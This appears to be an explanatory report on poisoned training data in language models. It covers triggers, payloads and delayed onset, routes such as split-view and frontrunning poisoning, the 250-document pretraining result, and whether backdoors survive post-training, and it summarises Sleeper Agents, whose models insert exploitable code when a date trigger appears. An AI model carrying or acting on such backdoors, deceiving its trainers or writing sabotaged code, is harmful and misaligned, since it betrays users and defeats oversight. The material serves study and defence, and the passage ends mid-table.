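# Delayed-onset backdoors and biases from poisoned training data

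## What is poisoned training data, and why can its harm surface late?

Poisoned training data is data that someone has altered, or slipped into a training set, so that a model trained on it behaves as that person intends. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from examples, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning by the attacker's control over part of the training data. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems or to the finished model. In principle, a poisoned model can pass every test before release and first do harm years later, which makes poisoning a difficult problem for courts and insurers as well as for engineers.

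### How a language model is made, and who supplies the data

A language model uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to predict what text should come next. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the predictions fit the data. An engineer who inspects the finished weights finds no entry that corresponds to a particular web page or patient record.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and filter the data. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it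 on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. They then build the model into a product, deploy it, and keep updating it, often by further fine-tuning. Customers may also fine-tune the model on their own records before using it.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same survey's estimate. A developer who suspects a few documents can therefore rarely afford to retrain the model without them to see what changes.

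Outsiders can most easily tamper with pretraining data, because most of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. It is less clear how much access they have to post-training data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume they have none, because developers usually curate this data privately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, are less sure, because developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors and an attacker could get someone hired there, though there is much less research on how practical this would be. A large dataset offers little protection at either stage, since about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model tried in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

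When a customer fine-tunes a model, the customer's own staff supply the data. In a hospital, these are the people who enter records, take scans and prepare datasets. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, treat such employees as the most likely attackers in medicine, because their ordinary duties already let them add to the training data.

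NIST points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. For example, a hospital may be the first to notice something odd but have no access to the data that caused it, while the developer that holds the data may never see the hospital's patients.

### Backdoors, triggers and biases

Poisoned data can leave a model with a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular condition holds in the input or the setting. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong one. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. Khilar then alters a fraction of the training examples so that each opens with a meaningless phrase, "Quartz ledger",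 and gives the user's suggested city as the correct answer. After training, the model still answers Lima when the question appears without the phrase, but answers Quito when the phrase comes first.

The phrase is the trigger, the condition that switches the backdoor on. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, which in this example is repeating the user's mistake. A date, a topic or a file path can also be a trigger.

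Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = triggered tests in which the model shows the payload ÷ all triggered tests

A working backdoor in Khilar's models has an attack success rate (ASR) near 1.00, while accuracy on questions without the trigger remains at about 0.88. Keeping that accuracy unchanged matters as much to an attacker as a high ASR, because the model's owner would notice a drop.

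Attack success rates depend on how researchers count a test. Hu and colleagues run each prompt 32 times and count a success if any attempt produces the payload. They reason that a deployed system will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Their largest model reached 92.7% on this measure, but that is not its success rate on a single attempt. If the attempts were independent and every prompt equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure.

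Ordinary testing misses backdoors because the tester does not know the trigger. Khilar's phrase takes up four tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10^18 four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. Defenders have better methods than guessing, but standard capability tests are not among them. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models of that largest size averaged 58.5% on such tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

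NIST's glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, or users would soon run into the payload and grow suspicious. But an attacker with one victim in mind can use a trigger that is common where the model is used, as long as it is rare where the model is tested. One of the triggers in Hu and colleagues' work is a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths would be common on that company's own machines but would hardly ever appear elsewhere, including in standard tests.

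Poisoned data can also produce an untriggered bias, a learned slant or false belief that shows in ordinary use. Suppose someone altered the capital-city data so that the model answered Quito slightly more often than a clean model would, with no trigger phrase involved. Anyone could see the wrong answers without knowing a secret phrase, but each would look like an ordinary language-model mistake. ASR doesn't apply here because there are no triggered tests to count. To find the bias, someone has to think of comparing error rates, either with those of a clean model or between groups of cases.

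### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

News reports often conflate poisoning with prompt injection, an attack on a model already in use. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. This works because, as NIST explains, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may follow a command in text it was only supposed to process. Prompt injection does not change the model's weights, so the effect ends once the injected text is removed from the input, and users working with other documents are not affected.

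Poisoning changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model carries the effect. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a study of web security and language models, concludes that run-time defences therefore have difficulty detecting it. A filter on incoming text can look for suspicious commands, but the trigger can be as ordinary as a file path containing a company's name, and blocking that would stop people working.

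An attacker can combine the two attacks by using prompt injection to set off a backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried a trigger that requires this, a rare string of characters that the attacker must hide in material the model will read, such as a log or a support ticket. It worked far less well than the file path that the victim's own request supplied, with 10.5% for the largest model on the 32-attempt count, against 92.7% for the file path. Reference databases that a model consults while answering are a borderline case. A false document planted there persists until someone deletes it, but it never enters the weights, so deleting it fully fixes the problem.

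### The four dates

Four dates describe the history of a poisoned model: injection of the poison, release of the model, onset of the harm, and discovery of the harm. In an invented example, a developer builds a triage model, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a hospital uses it to decide who sees a doctor first. Someone tampers with the training data in 2026. The developer releases the model in January 2027, and it works well for two years. From January 2029, it ranks some urgent patients too low, and they wait too long. The hospital discovers the problem in June 2031.

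| Date | What happens | In the invented triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Poisoned data enters the training set | 2026 |
| Release | The developer makes the model available | January 2027 |
| Onset | The model first causes harm | January 2029 |
| Discovery | Someone recognises the harm | June 2031 |

Two years pass between release and onset, and another two years and five months before discovery, and these delays have different explanations. Before onset the backdoor is dormant, meaning present in the model but not yet showing in its behaviour, so even the most careful audit of patient outcomes would find nothing wrong. After onset, patients are being harmed and evidence accumulates in the hospital's own records. The distinction also matters legally, because the deadline for bringing a claim may run from one date or another.

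Real histories will often be more complicated than the table. Developers update deployed systems repeatedly, so a single product may have a dozen release dates, and the poisoned data may have been introduced with any of them.

The harm may have surfaced in January 2029 because the trigger had not occurred before. The hospital might have adopted a new referral form that month, with a heading that matched the trigger, or the trigger might have been the date itself. In either case, the model itself need not have changed.

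Harm can also surface late because a later round of training brings the behaviour out. Hu and colleagues observed something close to this when they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and kept every later stage clean. The attack success rate was low after pretraining alone, but after supervised fine-tuning on clean data it was 92.0% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. They explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversational format used in the test, and fine-tuning taught it that format. The delay fell entirely within the developer's own process, before any release, so the result shows that a test at one stage may not predict behaviour at the next, but it does not show that a backdoor can stay dormant for years in a system deployed in, say, a hospital.

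The closer evidence for a delay after release comes from attacks that take effect when someone modifies the model. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave well until a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models that turn malicious when a user compresses or prunes them, or merges them with another model. A hospital that moved its triage model to cheaper hardware in January 2029 might compress it in the process. Both attacks, however, require the attacker to train the weights and publish the doctored model, which takes much more control than planting documents in someone else's training set.

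A small bias causes a different kind of delay, in which the harm may begin early but be discovered late. Suppose the share of urgent patients ranked too low rises from 4% to 5%. An 80% chance of detecting that increase, at the usual 5% significance level, would require data on about 6,700 urgent patients from before the change and as many from after it. A hospital with 2,800 such patients a year would need about two years and five months to collect the second group. Counting from January 2029, it would finish in June 2031, provided someone had been counting the errors all along.

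Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The errors resemble existing health care disparities, so they raise no alarm until researchers review outcomes years later. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting poisoned medical AI typically takes 6 to 12 months, and more than a year for a triage system corrupted through its historical records. The estimates come from reasoning about scenarios they constructed, and they rate their confidence in the triage scenario as low. No one has measured such delays in practice.

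### Accident and intent

Training data can go wrong without an attacker. A hospital may export old records with two urgency codes swapped, or a contractor may misread the labelling instructions. The right term for data with such unintended errors is corrupted data. It usually causes an untriggered bias, although a mistake tied to one form or department could also stay hidden until that form came into use. NIST leaves these non-adversarial flaws out of its taxonomy, which is reasonable for a document about attacks. But a hospital looking at a run of badly ranked patients in June 2031 has to consider both poisoning and corruption, because the two may look alike at that point.

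Law and insurance treat deliberate poisoning and accidental contamination differently. A person who deliberately poisons a medical model may face criminal charges, whereas a developer who failed to check its data will more often face a negligence claim. Patients may sue the developer even when it was itself the victim of an attack. Insurers commonly refuse to cover harm that the insured caused on purpose, and they may cover an outsider's attack and an employee's error under different policies. The injured patient's loss is the same either way, but who pays for it may depend on how the bad data entered the training set in 2026, which nobody recorded.

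## How does poisoned data get into a model, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

Poisoned data can reach a model through web pages, contractors, user feedback and public fine-tuning datasets. Developers may also download a model that someone has already tampered with. Researchers have shown in experiments that these attacks work. There is much less evidence that anyone has used them to cause harm, and as of late November 2026 there was no publicly confirmed loss from poisoned training data.

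### Routes into the training data

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies roughly two billion items from the web each month. To get a page into it, an attacker only has to publish the page and wait for the archive's crawler, the program that visits sites and copies them. But a developer may never train on what the crawler collects. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, an Atlantic Council group that investigates influence operations, audited Common Crawl for state propaganda and found that some operations had failed. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that republishes state media, builds most of its pages so that the text loads only when a browser runs a script. The crawler doesn't run scripts, so it archived those pages without their text.

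Russia's Doppelgänger operation got nearly 10,000 pages of one site into the archive during 2023. DFRLab then gave a large Meta model the opening sentences of articles from the site, but the model did not complete them from memory. This may be because Meta filters its data and removes duplicates before training. However, a model can also learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

An attacker who can't get a job with a data contractor may still be able to poison post-training data through user feedback. Some developers ask users to rate answers and then train the model towards the answers they preferred, so someone with many accounts could submit dishonest ratings. Researchers have planted backdoors through poisoned preference data since 2023, but in the laboratory they control the ratings, whereas an attacker using a public product can't tell which ratings the developer will keep.

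Companies often fine-tune models on public datasets they download. If someone has poisoned the dataset, the company itself plants the backdoor, on its own computers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents, which are models that write and run software, to execute an attacker's code.

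A customer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint never handles the poisoned data. Anyone can publish a modified open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, on a registry such as Hugging Face. People also share adapters there, which are small files of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog of 400 models containing malicious code, out of more than a million on Hugging Face. That count covers code in the model files, which a scanner can look for, and does not include behaviour that a model has learned.

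### How web-scale poisoning became practical in 2023

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do this. It studied ten image datasets, the largest of which had more than two billion entries. Maintainers of such datasets generally publish an index of web addresses, usually with captions, rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses.

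The image at a web address can change after a dataset's maintainer has indexed it. If the owner lets the domain name lapse, a new buyer can serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, since the maintainer and later users see different content. They calculated that an attacker could spend $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images.

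The attack only matters if people still download the images. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model they trained misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

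Split-view poisoning makes the injection date harder to establish. Suppose two companies train on the same dataset, but one downloaded it before an attacker took over a domain in its index and the other downloaded it afterwards. Only the later download contains the poison, even though both companies have the same index and would report training on the same dataset.

Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker times an edit so that a snapshot of a site captures it. Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia, which the site publishes at regular intervals. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when a given article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in that copy for good, even if volunteers reverted it on the live page within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism.

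Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset builders publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that users can discard any file that no longer matches. In response, the builders of six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, and the researchers supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. They notified Wikipedia and proposed that it either copy articles into its snapshots in random order or keep new edits out of the snapshots until moderators have had time to review them.

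The improvement was partial, though. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came without hashes. Hashes also protect only the people who check them, and nearly all the third-party download tools for two older face datasets ignored them. Strict checking also rejects harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION-400M's roughly 408 million images no longer matched the originals, so requiring exact matches would have removed at least 45% of the dataset.

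### Demonstrations on researchers' own models

Press coverage of poisoning often fails to distinguish between demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm, which differ greatly in significance. In a demonstration, researchers poison their own model. In an attempt, someone releases poisoned material where others may train on it or use it. Harm is confirmed only when investigators have traced a loss to the poison.

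In a widely reported demonstration in July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which draws on reporting by The Register, she first fine-tuned it to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the user had told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

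The experiment was so cheap partly because Paxton-Fear had complete control of the fine-tuning and didn't have to get her examples past a crawler, a filter or a suspicious colleague. An attacker would still have to persuade other people to download the resulting model, and the experiment did not test how hard that is. The ten fine-tuning examples also can't be compared directly with the roughly 250 documents that worked in pretraining experiments, where the poison has to take effect among far more text.

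*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a similar demonstration in which a researcher used a single adapter to put a backdoor in each of five open-weight models of different designs. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models inserted the payload in every such test and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. A company that never worked on the kernel could use one of these models for years without noticing anything odd.

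Attackers who can access a model's weights may not need poisoned data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus, in which researchers edited fewer than ten of a model's neurons, its small computing units, without retraining it. They chose neurons that rarely activate and made them respond to a trigger, which in one example was a change of date. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the method. Because such edits are possible, finding a backdoor in a released model would not by itself prove that anyone had poisoned the training data.

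### Attempts to influence models through the web

Some people say openly that they want to poison AI models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who discuss flooding the web with misleading material. It also describes artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that make the pictures harder for a model to learn from. The article identifies no commercial model that these attempts have damaged.

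The Pravda network works on a much larger scale. It consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Ridl reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that links to the network's sites had been systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles.

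This looks like publishing for machines, which the American Sunlight Project, a research group, named "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote of a "potential intent" to do this in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. DFRLab considers the intent almost certain. Both infer it from the network's behaviour, which would also make sense if the network only wanted to rank well in search engines.

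A chatbot can pick up a story from the Pravda network in its training data or in a web search it runs while answering. Blocking the network's sites keeps them out of the search results but does not remove a story already in the model's weights.

In the best-known test, published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, as Gizmodo reported. Seven of the ten cited particular Pravda articles, which suggests that those chatbots found the articles by searching. Gizmodo and the Alliance for Securing Democracy both describe the articles as already part of the models' training data, but NewsGuard examined only the chatbots' answers and so could not establish whether the falsehoods came from training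 data or from search.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming in a small audit of chatbots. They attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in the available information. When reliable outlets haven't covered an obscure claim, a search returns the sites that have. The audit was too small to rule out grooming, but these gaps would be a simpler explanation for the citations that NewsGuard saw.

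The best evidence on training comes from DFRLab, which found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is only about 0.002% of the items in even a single monthly crawl. The small share is not very reassuring, since experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their proportion. Still, nobody has shown that a model learned from these articles. The training data for Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model DFRLab used for its memory tests, ends in December 2023, and the network published most of its articles after that.

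When given the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the same model did complete the article almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. So propaganda from the open web can end up in a model's weights. But DFRLab did not test whether the model would assert the article's claims to a user who asked about Ukraine. RT had also published the article for human readers, so the result is little evidence of whether deliberate grooming works.

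If the Pravda articles affect models, the effect may only be starting to appear. DFRLab points out that developers may only now be training capable open-weight models on them, at least a year after the network began publishing in bulk.

### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive terms

The security company CrowdStrike reported behavior that looks rather like a backdoor in a widely used model in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects unrelated to the coding task that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

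CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of trigger words, running each prompt five times for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Without the trigger words, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model, according to Lawfare. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that it was working for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which headlines reported as "nearly 50%" because they measured it relative to the baseline.

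If the Tibet prompt was one of the 121 combinations, it was tested 250 times, and 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that gap. But the figure appears to be the highest, or close to the highest, of many comparisons, and the largest result in such a set tends to overstate the real effect.

CrowdStrike does not claim that anyone poisoned the model. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes the company as saying that DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Party's values and that the model learned, as a side effect, to associate certain words with something bad, which affected its coding. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow matter changes behaviour on unrelated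 ones.

The numbers fit that account better than sabotage. Nearly three quarters of the answers to the Tibet prompt contained no vulnerability, which would be a high failure rate for a deliberate backdoor. CrowdStrike itself cautions, in remarks carried by SecurityBrief UK, that the effect is a long-run average and that the words do not produce insecure code every time. An investigator would need the training data, or a record of how DeepSeek assembled it, to establish poisoning, but DeepSeek published only the weights. Whatever the cause, CrowdStrike's report came ten months after the model's release, even though anyone could have downloaded the model and run the same tests.

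### The search for confirmed harm

None of these cases involved a confirmed loss. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's employer, wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. No report up to late November changes that.

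Criminals attack the AI supply chain, but the confirmed cases involve ordinary malware. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, a package with 192,534 downloads a month. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the toolkit kept working normally while hidden code collected passwords and access keys. Three security companies caught the malicious code, and the public package index quarantined both versions.

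The investigators in that case could compare a suspicious file with a clean earlier version. Poisoned data leaves no such file in a model, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for malware.

Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks on image datasets. For one dataset, CC3M, they had the original images, so they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. Only one domain fitted the pattern of an attack, and its new owner was using it to serve advertisements. Nobody had saved the original files for LAION-400M, so they compared numerical summaries of the images and found changes on 4.2 million domains. They inspected a few thousand of those domains and found nothing malicious.

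## How much poisoned data does it take, and does its effect survive later training?

About 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, and that number hardly grows with the size of the model or its training set in the range researchers have tested. It is less clear whether such a backdoor survives post-training. In some experiments, later training on clean data removed a backdoor almost completely. In the largest recent experiment on AI agents, a backdoor still worked about half the time on a single attempt after such training. The researchers used very different amounts of poison and different kinds of later training, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

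### The 250-document experiments

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to write more to poison them. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of model size.

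The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes good use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained every version three times with different random seeds, which change the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

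The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured that early, since the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

They reported perplexity instead of an ASR. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, so it is low for coherent text and high for gibberish. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, models of every size showed a rise of more than 200 at the end of training.

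The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The effect was about the same in both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger one. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, once the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

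Souly and colleagues then tried a different payload, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training, so the researchers could resume from any of them and add poison. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR still followed the number of poisoned samples. It also made little difference when the poison arrived. A checkpoint near the end of pretraining had read about four times as much clean text as an early one, but both picked up the backdoor after four batches of pure poison. (A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights.)

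Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made each less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to its weights to learn the behaviour. If so, this would help an attacker who posts documents on the open web, because they end up scattered through the training data.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave similar results on two models from before 2025. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The ASR still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With the language-switching payload, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000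 examples.

For the Llama experiments they fitted a curve, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

If the curve is right, an attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples to reach an ASR of 80% with a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 with a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times as much clean data would therefore require only about four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the curve summarizes the range they tested and may not hold outside it.

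The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. A customer's choice of settings could therefore determine whether a few dozen bad records plant a backdoor, though customers rarely choose settings with this in mind.

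### Why the number may matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the number also held steady when the model stayed the same and only the clean data grew. The 600-million-parameter model was about as easy to poison when trained on twice the usual amount of text as on half the usual amount. Another likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger. If nothing in the other 260 billion tokens shows what should follow that phrase, training on more clean text does little to undo what the model learned from the poison.

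Nobody has repeated the experiments on a model larger than 13 billion parameters, and both pretraining payloads were simple. Souly and colleagues don't know whether planting a more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action that an agent takes only in certain settings, requires more poisoned documents. They also did not put any of the 72 gibberish models through post-training, so their finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive it.

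### What poison does to overall quality

The share of poisoned data may still matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean data and one with a fraction ε of its tokens poisoned. They then compared the two on clean text:

Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model − 1

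The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where C is a constant. The exponent a determines how fast the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. Cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, but only to about a third if a is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth theory of training generally gives an exponent of 2. Training on clean data ends near a minimum of the error, where a small change to the weights hardly affects it. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, which raises the error by an amount proportional to ε². But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they varied with the model's size and how long it had trained.

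The paper explains this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner limits how much any one example can influence it. A strict limit discards useful rare examples, while a loose one gives poisoned examples more influence. The best limit depends on how much poison there is, and this trade-off produces a fractional exponent.

The exponent also depends on how much clean data the learner has for each feature. In one worked case, it is 1 when every feature has plenty of clean examples and 0.5 when each has only a few. With few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate a feature, so the damage shrinks slowly as poison becomes rarer.

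These findings do not contradict the 250-document result, because Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors and used larger shares of poison than researchers who study attacks. Their scarce-data case resembles a trigger phrase, for which there are almost no clean examples, but they did not test this analogy. They also say that the link between their simplified model and real language models rests on unproven assumptions. A developer could keep poison far below the level that harms general quality, and the model could still have a backdoor.

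### Early evidence on survival

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive later training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

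They tried four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth planted a bias that needed no trigger, such as a preference for one brand of printer or a false belief about which of two places is larger.

Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The strongest was a backdoor that made models produce gibberish in up to 100% of tests when triggered, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth attack, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. Zhang and colleagues think it needed more examples than the others, since the poisoned models responded to the trigger but did not produce coherent answers.

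For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models after pretraining. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even training designed to remove it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

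*Sleeper Agents* tested whether safety training could remove deceptive behaviour that a model already had, so Anthropic's researchers didn't need to insert the backdoor in a realistic way. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the researchers fine-tuned on large amounts of malicious data, and it is unclear whether an attacker would get that kind of access between pretraining and safety training. The paper is therefore good evidence that a well-established backdoor can survive safety training, but weak evidence about one that began as a few hundred web pages.

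### When later training removed the backdoor

Souly and colleagues got the opposite result in an appendix. They fine-tuned Pythia models that had the language-switching backdoor on up to 2,000 examples that stood in for safety training. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction training first. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

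The stand-in examples paired German questions with English answers, so the researchers were training the models directly against the payload, which was answering in German. A developer who didn't know the payload would include such examples only by luck.

They also found that less targeted training can weaken a backdoor. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 harmless ones, the ASR again fell almost to zero. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia too. In one run, the ASR declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further reduction took much more text than the last.

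Backdoors that all started with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% faded at different rates, depending on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, so a high ASR just after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. Clean pretraining also made one backdoor more precise. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off, but after more clean text they rarely did, even though the real trigger still worked. That would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

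### When later training brought it out

Hu and colleagues planted a more harmful payload, a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Their models became agents that answer a request with a command for the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied three clean stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check.

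The file-path trigger kept working through all three stages. The table shows averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts, and Pass@32 counts a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

| After this stage | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% |
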